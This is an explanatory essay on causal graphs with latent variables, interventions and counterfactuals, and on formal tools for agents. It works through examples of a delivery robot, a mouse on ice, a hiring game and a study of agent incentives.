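# Causal graphs with latent variables and what agents would have done: interventions, counterfactuals and their limits

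## What does it mean to ask what an agent would have done?

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what. Its nodes are variables, such as the weather or a driver's choice of road, and an arrow from X to Y means X affects Y directly. Usually some causes, called latent variables, are missing from the data because nobody measured them or nobody could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the field to the 1920s and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright. Much of its present form comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

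Many people use causal graphs to find out what a drug or a tax does. Others use them to study agents, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of some aim, such as a person, a company or a trained AI system. They often ask what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, for example whether a robot would have arrived on time if it had taken the other road. They also ask what the agent would have done in different circumstances, for example whether the robot would have taken the other road if the weather had been different. These two kinds of question require quite different information to answer. The question about arriving on time can itself be read in three ways, each with a different answer.

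### The equations behind the arrows

A causal graph shows which variables depend on which, and a structural causal model also specifies how. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as a set of latent variables, a set of observed variables, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the latent variables. Each function computes its variable's value from the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and some of the latent variables. The functions are deterministic, so all randomness comes from the latent variables, and their values determine everything else in the model. The arrows may not form a cycle, which guarantees a single solution.

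The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and 0 if not. How well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill. With the knob at 3, the gas connected, the igniter pressed and meat on the grill, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone poured in kerosene and lit it with a match, the flame would burn at 1 regardless of the gas level and the igniter. To model this, we replace the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and leave every other equation alone. In the new solution, the meat is rare, but the gas level is still 3 because the change travels only forwards along the arrows.

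Replacing one equation in this way is an intervention, usually written do(flame = 1). In a softer kind of intervention, the new equation is a different rule instead of a constant. Both kinds rest on the assumption that we can change one mechanism without disturbing the others. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, calls this modularity. It is plausible for a gas grill but less plausible for agents.

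Latent variables cause trouble when one of them affects two observed variables. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a game in which someone rolls two dice and reveals only their sum and their difference. A listener who hears that the sum is 2 can be certain that the difference is 0, since both dice must show 1. But if the person with the dice decides to announce "2" no matter what the dice show, the difference is 0 in one roll out of six, as it would be without the announcement. The sum and the difference carry information about each other although neither affects the other, because both depend on the dice. A common cause like this is called a confounder. When it is latent, graphs commonly show it as a double-headed arrow between the two variables it affects.

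### One icy road, three answers

A delivery robot can take a highway or a side road. The highway is icy with probability 0.2. The robot senses whether the highway is icy, and takes it with probability 0.9 when it is clear and 0.1 when it is icy. The robot is late only if it takes an icy highway. An analyst has a log of the robot's routes and arrival times but no record of the ice, so the ice is latent in the data even though the robot detects it.

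As a structural causal model, this has two observed variables, route and arrival. The route is a function of the ice and of a random draw inside the robot, which is a second latent variable. The arrival is a function of the route and the ice. Since the ice appears in both equations, it is a confounder. There are four kinds of day:

| Road | Route taken | Probability | Actual arrival | Arrival if on the highway |
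|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | highway | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | on time | on time |
| clear | side road | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | on time | on time |
| icy | highway | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | late | late |
| icy | side road | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | on time | late |

Suppose the analyst picks a day from the log and sees that the robot took the highway. To find the probability that the robot was on time, the analyst conditions on the route. The robot takes the highway with probability 0.74, and it both takes the highway and arrives on time with probability 0.72, so P(on time | highway) = 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. The route is evidence about the ice, because the robot rarely takes the highway when it senses ice.

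Now an engineer overrides the robot and sends it down the highway every day. This is an intervention, which replaces the route's old equation with "route = highway", so the route no longer gives any information about the road. The robot is on time whenever the highway is clear, so P(on time | do(highway)) = 0.80. An engineer relying on the log would expect a late delivery on one highway day in 37, but the robot would be late one day in five on average.

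The last case is a particular day on which the robot took the side road. Would it have been on time on the highway? This is a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened in a case whose actual course is known. The standard calculation has three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the latent variables from what happened. Side-road days have a total probability of 0.26, and 0.08 of that belongs to clear roads. Given the side road, then, the highway was clear with probability 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. (The robot's punctual arrival adds nothing here, since it is always on time by the side road.)
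2. Change the equation. Replace the robot's rule for choosing a route with "route = highway".
3. Recompute, using the updated probabilities for the ice. The robot is on time exactly when the highway is clear, so the answer is 0.31.

All three calculations use the same equation for lateness but average over different sets of days. Conditioning averages over the days when the robot chose the highway, which are nearly all clear. The intervention averages over every day. The counterfactual averages over the days when the robot stayed off the highway, mostly for good reason. An order to take the highway changes nothing on the days when the robot would have taken it anyway, so the intervention's result is a weighted average of the other two: 0.74 × 0.97 + 0.26 × 0.31 ≈ 0.80.

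The three steps that give the 0.31 keep the ice as it was when we suppose that the robot took the highway. On the standard reading, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains, "had X been x" refers to an outside action or spontaneous change that enforces X = x with as little change to the mechanisms as possible, and this affects only what is downstream of X. The ice is upstream of the route. A natural objection is that this robot hardly ever drives onto ice, so if it had taken the highway, the road would have been clear and the robot would have been on time. This is backtracking, which means reasoning from the supposed action back to its causes. Backtracking is acceptable in ordinary English, but it is a poor way to judge a choice, because taking the highway doesn't change whether there is ice on it.

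Bareinboim and colleagues work through a similar medical case with a worse result. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Doctors go by hypertension, a symptom that only resistant patients show, and give a drug to 90% of the patients with it and 10% of those without it. On the drug, every resistant patient survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. The drug looks excellent in the records, where 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. Yet only 25% of the population would survive if everyone took it, against 40% if nobody did. About 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived on the drug, and about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died on it. The drug is harmful on average, but the doctors gave it mostly to resistant patients, whom it helps, and the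 records alone don't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of that choice.

### What each kind of question requires

Pearl arranges the three kinds of question as rungs of a ladder: seeing, doing and imagining. A single procedure can answer all three. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that if the action step is empty, the procedure reduces to plain conditioning. If there is no evidence, the first step changes nothing and the procedure reduces to an intervention. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) applies the same procedure to AI agents, replacing only the equation for the action and holding the other equations and the background conditions fixed.

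Most of the difficulty lies in the first step. *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2024), a survey, calls the other two straightforward. In the robot example, inferring the ice took only one division because every probability was given. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the answers to counterfactual questions depend strongly on the details of the model, including exactly how the noise enters the equations. The three answers about the icy road would be the same however one wrote the robot's random draw into its equation, but answers to questions about the robot's own random choices would depend on how it was written.

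The rungs also require different information. A log is enough for conditioning. An experimenter can estimate the effect of an intervention with a randomised trial, in which a coin flip replaces the usual causes of the treatment. Counterfactuals require the structural equations, or at least some of their properties, according to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a more general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one rung leaves some questions on the rungs above it open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is a model in which the outcome simply copies the treatment.

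One of their examples shows how this can happen. In the data, treatment and recovery look like two independent fair coins. In one model that fits the data, the treatment does nothing. In another, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4, but the patients who would benefit never get the treatment of their own accord, so the data come out the same. Collecting more records therefore could not distinguish the two models.

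Some of these questions can still be answered despite the theorem. For example, an analyst who has the robot's log and has also run the highway experiment can recover the 0.31 without measuring the ice. The experiment gives 0.80, and the days on which the robot chose the highway and arrived on time account for 0.72 of that. The remaining 0.08 must come from the side-road days, which make up 0.26 of the total, and 0.08/0.26 is about 0.31. This works because there are only two routes. With a third, the remainder would be a sum of two unknowns, and the analyst would need another assumption to split it.

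### Putting the agent in the graph

So far the robot's choice has been one more equation, like those for a flame or a pair of dice. That is enough for computing probabilities, but it doesn't explain why the robot chooses as it does. Decision theorists have long had a tool for this, the influence diagram, which they designed to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses it to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to pursue an objective.

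A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of nodes. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares or rectangles, represent what the agent controls. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, represent what it tries to maximize, and no arrows lead out of them. All other nodes are chance variables. An arrow into a decision node marks something the agent knows when it chooses. In the icy road example, arrows run from ice to route, from ice to arrival, from route to arrival, and from both route and arrival to a utility node. The ice has its own node because the robot responds to it. Whether an agent can observe a variable is separate from whether the analyst has data on it, and in this example the robot observes the ice but the analyst has no data on it.

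A decision node has no equation until the agent supplies one. That equation is the agent's policy, a possibly random rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. For example, a policy might be to take the highway with probability 0.9 if it is clear and 0.1 if it is icy. With the policy in place, the diagram is an ordinary structural causal model, and conditioning, interventions and counterfactuals all work as before.

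The model also gives each policy an expected utility, which is its total utility averaged over all chance outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for arriving on time and none for arriving late, and loses 3 points for the battery charge it uses on the side road. On a clear day it gets 10 points by taking the highway and 7 by taking the side road. On an icy day it gets 0 on the highway and 7 on the side road. With the probabilities in the table, the robot's policy has an expected utility of 9.02. Always taking the highway would give 8, and the best policy, which takes the highway when it is clear and the side road when it is icy, gives 9.4. A policy is optimal if no other policy exceeds its expected utility, and much of the theory of agents in causal graphs assumes that the agent has found an optimal policy or something close to it.

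Once the graph includes decisions, we can say how the two questions from the beginning differ. "Would the robot have been on time on the highway?" is about the consequences of an action. We answer it by intervening on the decision node, which deletes the policy. The robot's reasons for choosing matter only in the first of the three steps, where its actual choice is evidence about the ice. If there is no past occasion to explain, as with the engineer's standing order, those reasons don't matter at all.

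"Would the robot have taken the highway if things had been different?" is a question about the choice itself. To answer it, one changes something else and keeps the policy in the model, because the policy determines the choice. Sometimes this is easy. If a road crew melts the ice every night, the robot senses a clear road and takes the highway nine times in ten. But suppose the owner fits tyres that grip ice, so that the robot is never late. The tyres change the equation for arrival, which is downstream of the route. Changes travel only downstream, so if the policy stays the same, the robot will still avoid icy highways nine times in ten, for 3 points each time. If instead the robot learns about the tyres, or its designers retrain it, the best policy is to take the highway every day, for the full 10 points.

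Here a change to one mechanism has altered another, which modularity was supposed to rule out. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that agents choose their policies in light of how the rest of the system works, so models that contain agents break the assumption that mechanisms are independent of one another. Anyone who asks what an agent would choose must therefore say whether the change comes before or after the agent settles its policy. Standard causal models don't draw this distinction because they contain no strategic agents. Questions about choices are harder than questions about consequences because an agent may respond to the very change one is asking about.

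We can't always stick to easier questions about an action's consequences, because a consequence may itself be another agent's decision. In a recurring example from the work of Hammond and colleagues, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system, which sees whether the worker has a degree but not their temperament, decides whether to offer them a job. Whether a worker who skipped university would have got the job with a degree depends on what the system would have decided. If only that worker had acted differently and the system's rule had stayed the same, we can look up what the rule does with a degree. If the law had sent everyone to university, a degree would no longer indicate temperament, and a firm that knew this would have reason to use a different hiring rule.

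## Would the agent adapt if its situation were changed?

If the delivery robot gets tyres that grip ice, whether it starts taking icy highways depends on whether it learns about the tyres. The equation for arrival changes in either case, but the robot's policy changes only if it learns about them. An ordinary causal graph cannot show this difference because it has no node for the policy.

Hammond and colleagues give every variable in their graphs an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, whose value is the rule that sets the original variable. For ice, this rule is the probability of ice. For arrival, it is the equation that determines arrival from route and ice, and for route, it is the robot's policy. Mechanism variables can have arrows between them. An arrow from arrival's mechanism to the policy means that the robot would use a different policy if routes led to arrivals in a different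 way.

A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, so its effects can travel along such arrows into the policy. A post-policy intervention changes the ordinary variable directly and leaves the policy unchanged. "Pre" and "post" refer to what the agent knows when it settles its policy, not to the date of the change. If the owner fitted the tyres a year ago and neither the robot nor its designers ever found out, the intervention is post-policy.

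### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a very small example, in which a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse can't see which. It gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it.

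A mouse that goes right finds the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The total probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should go right.

Now someone moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. A mouse that cannot adapt still goes right, and finds the cheese with probability 0.30. A mouse that can adapt goes left and is back at 0.70. The same happens if the cheese stays put and the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If both things happen at once, the two reversals cancel out and the mouse should go right after all:

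| Mouse ends up where it meant to go | Cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

To make the idea of intervening on a mechanism concrete, Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the mouse plays the game repeatedly and can learn only from earlier rounds. The experimenter intervenes on a mechanism by making the same change in every round, so that the mouse has time to learn about it. The experimenter measures a mechanism by watching many rounds after the mouse's behaviour has settled. An ordinary, post-policy intervention changes a single round after that point, so the mouse cannot prepare for it.

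Repetition also explains why the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy seems to run backwards in time, from a consequence to the choice that leads to it. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The reward rule affects the reward in round one, and that reward affects the policy in round two. If we leave the round-one choice and reward out of the graph and merge the two rounds' mechanism variables, we are left with an arrow from the reward rule to the policy, which is shorthand for learning from past consequences.

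### What makes something an agent?

So far we have assumed that the mouse is an agent. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

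The rock blocks the pipe as well as any purpose-made plug, which shows that looking at what a system does isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed to recognize agents by whether an objective gives a compact description of their behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this may count systems like the rock as agents, although they do the optimal thing by accident. The proposal also has trouble with the mouse, because its whole behaviour is "go right", a description too short to compress.

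The mouse's policy responds both to how slippery the floor is and to where the cheese tends to be. An experiment can test whether the mouse cares about its own position only as a way to get the cheese. If someone handed out the cheese by coin flip, wherever the mouse ended up, and the mouse knew this, it would have no reason to adjust to the ice. This suggests that its position mattered only for getting the cheese. No such experiment can make the cheese irrelevant, because the cheese doesn't affect anything else in this model.

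A further check rules out responses that have nothing to do with consequences. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, its policy should no longer depend on where the cheese is. If the policy still changed whenever the cheese moved, those changes could not be for the sake of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V terminal if it meets two conditions. V's mechanism must still respond to W's when W no longer affects anything downstream, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects anything downstream. In the mouse's graph, the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy is terminal, but the arrow from the position's mechanism is not.

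### Discovering agents by experiment

The test leads to an algorithm that starts from a list of variables and finds the agents among them, along with what they want:

1. Take any two variables, mechanism variables included. Hold all the others fixed by intervention, vary one of the two, and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat for every pair, in both directions.
2. Run the two checks on each arrow between mechanism variables, and mark the terminal ones.
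3. If a terminal arrow enters a variable's mechanism, label that variable a decision. If a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, label it a utility. Everything else is a chance variable.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

Holding everything else fixed in the first step can lead the algorithm to find two agents in one program. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, a common design has two parts. A "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. If someone changes what the actions lead to, both parts behave differently. But if the critic's policy is held fixed, the actor behaves as before, because its only goal is to follow the critic's predictions. The algorithm therefore identifies the actor and critic as separate agents with different goals.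 A coarser choice of variables gives a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues accept that description too.

The algorithm provably recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Every agent plays optimally after every intervention, which requires it to know about the intervention. Agents break ties in a fixed way, so they never switch policy without a reason. Only a decision's mechanism responds to other mechanisms for the sake of the decision's consequences. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents. Finally, each agent's decisions and utilities must be connected to each other and separate from those of other agents.

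This last assumption excludes some cases worth covering. If a robot assistant shares its utility with the human it helps, the algorithm merges the two into one agent. If an agent's action affects its own payoff only through somebody else's reaction, the algorithm fails to detect the agent and labels its decision a chance variable.

The assumption about what the experimenter can do is also demanding, and the last row of the table shows why it matters. If the probability of cheese on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right is still best, so even a perfectly adaptable mouse behaves as before. The mouse also won't react to a drastic change that it hasn't had time to notice. Adapting to a change in the consequences of its actions is good evidence that a system is an agent, but a system that fails to adapt may still be one, because the change may not have altered which action was best or the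 system may not have known about it.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore adapt when taken together, so the combination counts as an agent.

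Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the program's behaviour depends on the consequences of its actions, and training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The training process therefore passes the test. Developers typically freeze the policy when training ends. If someone then swaps the controls for left and right, the policy keeps choosing "left" where left used to be correct, so it fails the test. Kenton and colleagues grant that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

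They say only that a frozen policy in general isn't an agent, which leaves room for exceptions. Suppose a mouse watches where the cheese turns up for ten rounds before choosing a side. If the cheese has been moved to the left, the fixed rule "go to the side where the cheese was more often" will send the mouse left without any retraining. Whether this is a frozen policy reacting to an observation or an agent adapting to a new mechanism depends on how one draws the graph.

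### Who decides what counts as a mechanism?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes this an objection to the whole approach. In its version of the example, the mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes to it. We can draw the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that affects both the mouse's choice and its success, or as a mechanism variable, since it determines which choices lead to cheese. The causal structure is essentially the same, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the second drawing. According to the paper, the theory doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism.

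The idea of repeated rounds partly answers the objection by distinguishing mechanisms, which stay the same for many rounds, from ordinary variables, which can change from one round to the next. But the modeller still decides how long a round lasts. If the cheese moves once a week, its position is an ordinary variable when a round is a week and a mechanism when a round is a minute. So I think the objection stands, although it is weaker where a system has an obvious training period followed by an obvious period of use.

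Kenton and colleagues point out that the algorithm's labels also depend on which variables the model includes. For example, a designer draws a blueprint, which determines what thermometer gets built, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness makes it the utility. Each labelling is reasonable, but "decision" and "utility" have a meaning only relative to a list of variables.

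MacDermott and colleagues propose to drop the yes-or-no test and measure a degree of goal-directedness instead. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and their measure puts a number on how much it helps. It works as follows:

1. Choose a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. This gives a range of predictions, from a hopeless agent to a perfect one.
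3. Find the prediction that best fits the system's actual behaviour, by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the actions taken.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

Suppose a mouse that sees the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this move a probability of 80%, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A 50% prediction scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 if the mouse cannot affect the utility, and rescaling the utility does not change it.

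This measure needs no mechanism variables, so it avoids the objection, but it also reveals less about whether a system would adapt. In the example of the mouse on the ice, the mouse can't see the cheese. As long as the cheese is mostly on the right, a mouse that always goes right gets the full 0.69 for pursuing it, even if it is a clockwork toy that can't turn left. When the cheese moves, the toy still scores 0.69, because the basic measure gives as much credit for reliably missing a goal as for reliably reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that counts worse-than-random performance as negative. On that variant the toy drops to −0.69 while an adaptable mouse stays at 0.69, but this difference appears only after the cheese has moved. They describe the measure's failure to generalize beyond the situation at hand as its main drawback and suggest applying it to behaviour under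 interventions, which they leave to future work.

The measure still depends on the choice of variables. Given a wide enough range of utility functions, every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would reveal little. Easy goals also lower the score, because more policies do well at them and doing well is therefore weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, the best policy scored 37.8 for the true reward when the goal region had length one, and between 16.8 and 21.4 when it was longer.

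### When agents respond to each other

With only one agent, the best policy is usually unique, and so is the answer to "what would it do if things were different?" With several agents, the answer may not be unique. In the hiring example, the worker's best policy depends on how the firm treats degrees, and the firm's best policy depends on which workers get degrees, so the mechanism variables for the two policies have arrows running both ways between them. Such a cycle can have several solutions, even though the graph of the ordinary variables has no cycles.

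The worker gets 5 for a job offer, and university costs 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, loses 2 for hiring a lazy one and loses 1 for turning a hard worker away. Half of all workers are hard-working. Hammond and colleagues assume that both sides play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each side's policy is the best available given the other's. There are three kinds:

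| Equilibrium | Who goes to university | Chance of a job with a degree | Chance of a job without one | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | nobody | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Some study | half of the hard-working | 1 | 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody studies | everybody | 1 | anything from 0 to 3/5 | 3.5 |

When nobody studies, the firm learns nothing from the lack of a degree. Hiring is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average and rejecting is worth −0.5, so the firm hires everyone. It never meets a graduate, so it doesn't matter what it would do with one. When everybody studies, a lazy worker gets 5 − 2 = 3. To keep lazy workers at university, the firm must hire people without degrees at most three times in five, since 5 × 3/5 is also 3. In the middle case, only a third of the workers without degrees are hard-working, which makes the firm indifferent between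 hiring and rejecting them.

If we merely observe that a worker went to university, their expected payoff is either 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. In the some-study equilibrium, only hard workers go, and they get 5 − 1 = 4. In the everybody-studies equilibrium, we learn nothing about a worker's temperament from their attendance, so the expected payoff is the average across both types, 3.5. The nobody-studies equilibrium is ruled out because it contradicts the observation.

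If instead someone sends the worker to university without the firm's knowledge, the intervention is post-policy and all three equilibria are possible. The worker pays 1.5 on average for the degree. In two of the equilibria the firm hires all graduates, so the worker gets 3.5. In the nobody-studies equilibrium the payoff is 5q − 1.5, where q is the firm's chance of hiring a graduate if it ever met one. As q can be anything, the answer can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. (Hammond and colleagues list the two extremes.)

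This spread remains even though we know the payoffs, the share of hard workers and that both sides play their best responses. Hiring records would show which equilibrium the two sides are in, but if nobody studies in that equilibrium, we could never learn q from the records, because no graduate ever applies.

A pre-policy intervention can make the question easier. Suppose the government announces a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. The firm knows that a degree is not evidence of temperament, so it hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff has only one possible value, 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. We could not have found this value by looking at cases where workers choose such a policy themselves, because no equilibrium of the original game contains it.

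When there is more than one answer, one can ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, report the highest and lowest values, or assign probabilities to the equilibria. For instance, a worker whom someone secretly sends to university can expect at most 3.5 in any equilibrium.

### Counterfactuals in a game

For counterfactuals, Hammond and colleagues extend the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Given some evidence and an intervention, they proceed like this:

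1. For each equilibrium that is consistent with the evidence, work out what the evidence implies about the latent variables.
2. Apply the intervention and find the equilibria of the changed game. Pair each original equilibrium with every new one that has the same policies wherever the intervention leaves policies alone.
3. For each pair, compute the outcome using the latent variables from the original equilibrium and the policies from the new one.

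The answer is the set of all the results. In symbols, with z for the evidence, e for the latent variables, and π and π′ for the original and the new policies, each pair contributes

P(x) = Σₑ P_π′(x | e) · P_π(e | z),

where x is the outcome in the changed game. (An intervention that is itself random brings in extra latent variables, which I have left out.)

After a post-policy intervention all policies stay as they were, so each equilibrium is paired only with itself. For a pre-policy intervention, one must decide which policies to keep. Hammond and colleagues mostly take the simplest option and recompute every policy. They acknowledge that this can discard information, because if the evidence reveals the policy of an agent whom the change cannot affect, that policy should carry over. Their alternative keeps as many policies as possible to stay close to the actual world, but takes more work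 to compute.

Suppose a worker's policy is never to go to university, and we ask what their expected payoff would have been if their policy had been always to go. Only the equilibrium in which nobody studies fits the evidence, so their actual expected payoff is 5. If the worker always goes and the firm knows it, a degree carries no information, the firm hires graduates, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. This counterfactual has a definite answer only because the firm adapts. Under the firm's old rule, the payoff would again be 5q − 1.5, which could be anywhere between −1.5 and 3.5.

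### Changes that only some agents know about

Hammond and colleagues treat an intervention as known either to every agent or to none. Often, though, only some agents know about a change. The worker may have another job offer that the firm hasn't heard of, while the firm has a new hiring quota that it keeps from the worker. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to such cases. They order the changes and group the agents by which ones they can see. They then solve the game as it looks to one group, fix that group's policies, apply the next changes, and repeat for each remaining group. Because a later step can also undo an earlier change, the method covers any combination of who knows what.

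Mishra and colleagues give the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which Alice and Bb each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each spends a year in jail, and if both defect, each spends two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. In the only equilibrium, both defect and spend a total of four years in jail. Suppose the authorities decide to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. From her point of view, mutual cooperation is now also an equilibrium. Mishra and colleagues assume that she therefore cooperates half the time. Bob, who doesn't know about the offer, always defects. The offer of leniency therefore raises the expected total to half of 5 plus half of 4, or 4.5 years. The result would be the same if the offer were a lie.

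It depends on Alice being rather incautious. Under the new terms, if Bob cooperates, she goes free whether she cooperates or defects, but if he defects, she still does better to defect. So if she had any doubt that Bob would cooperate, she would defect as before.

Mishra and colleagues also look at commitment, where one agent fixes its policy in advance. A leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

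| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader plays top, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower responds with left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows it, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. The leader can do even better by committing to play top with probability 2/3. The follower is then just willing to choose right, and the leader gets about 3.67 on average. But if the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower stays with left. The paper's text gives the leader's payoff in that case as 2, but by its payoff table the leader gets 1, which is worse than making no commitment.

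## Which parts of its environment does an agent have reason to respond to or influence?

The delivery robot has reason to respond to ice and reason to make sure that it arrives on time. We could show this by working out its best policy, but that requires exact probabilities and payoffs, which an outsider rarely has. Everitt and colleagues show that the arrows of a causal influence diagram are often enough. They define four concepts, each with a test on the graph. Value of information and response incentives concern what an agent would respond to, while value of control and instrumental control incentives concern what it would influence. All four assume an agent that makes a single decision optimally.

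### What is worth knowing?

A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. Let V be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. Then X has value of information if

V(with an arrow X → D) > V(without it),

where D is the decision. The robot's best policy is worth 9.4 points. If it couldn't sense the ice, it could do no better than the 8 points from always taking the highway, so sensing the ice is worth 1.4 points.

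To test for value of information on the graph, we add the arrow X → D if it is missing. We then check whether X still carries information about any utility downstream of the decision, once we know the decision and everything else the agent observes. The rule for checking this is called d-separation. Information can travel along a path of arrows in either direction. Knowing the middle variable of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) blocks the path. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless we know B or something downstream of it. For example, the roll of one die gives no information about the roll of another unless we know their sum.

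If every path is blocked, X gives no further information about the utility, so a policy that ignores X can do as well as one that uses it. If a path is open, Everitt and colleagues prove that for some choice of numbers in the model, the agent does better by using X. In the simplest case, the result of a coin flip is passed along the path to both X and the utility, and the agent gets 1 for guessing it correctly, which it always does if it sees X and does half the time otherwise.

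A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In symbols, for every optimal policy there must be a value x and a setting e of the latent variables such that

Dₓ(e) ≠ D(e),

where Dₓ is the decision the agent would make under do(X = x). The agent need not observe X itself. If cold air causes the ice, the robot has a response incentive on the air temperature, since a warmer night would change its route. Yet a thermometer would be worthless to it, because it already senses the ice.

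The test for a response incentive on X starts by deleting every arrow into the decision from an observation that fails the test for value of information. The graph allows the incentive if a directed path from X to the decision remains. An optimal agent can ignore useless observations, so a change in X can force a change in the decision only through a useful one.

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their model, race affects which school a student attends, which affects their education and hence their grades. Gender has no effect on grades. The test deletes the arrow from gender but keeps the one from the school, so there is a response incentive on race but not on gender. Every optimal predictor would therefore predict different grades for some applicants had their race been different. Hiding the school from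 the predictor removes this incentive, but race then gains value of information, so the predictor would have reason to use a new input that correlated with race.

### What is worth changing?

A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by also choosing the rule that sets it:

max over π and g of E[U_g] > max over π of E[U],

where π is the policy and g is the new rule for X. If the robot could keep the highway clear, it would get 10 points every day instead of 9.4 on average, so control of the ice is worth 0.6. For the graphical test, delete the useless observation arrows as before and look for a directed path from X to a utility. The path may pass through the decision, because an agent can also gain from controlling what it sees.

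But the robot cannot control the ice. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that value of control overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy. For example, a chess program would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program could do nothing to cause this.

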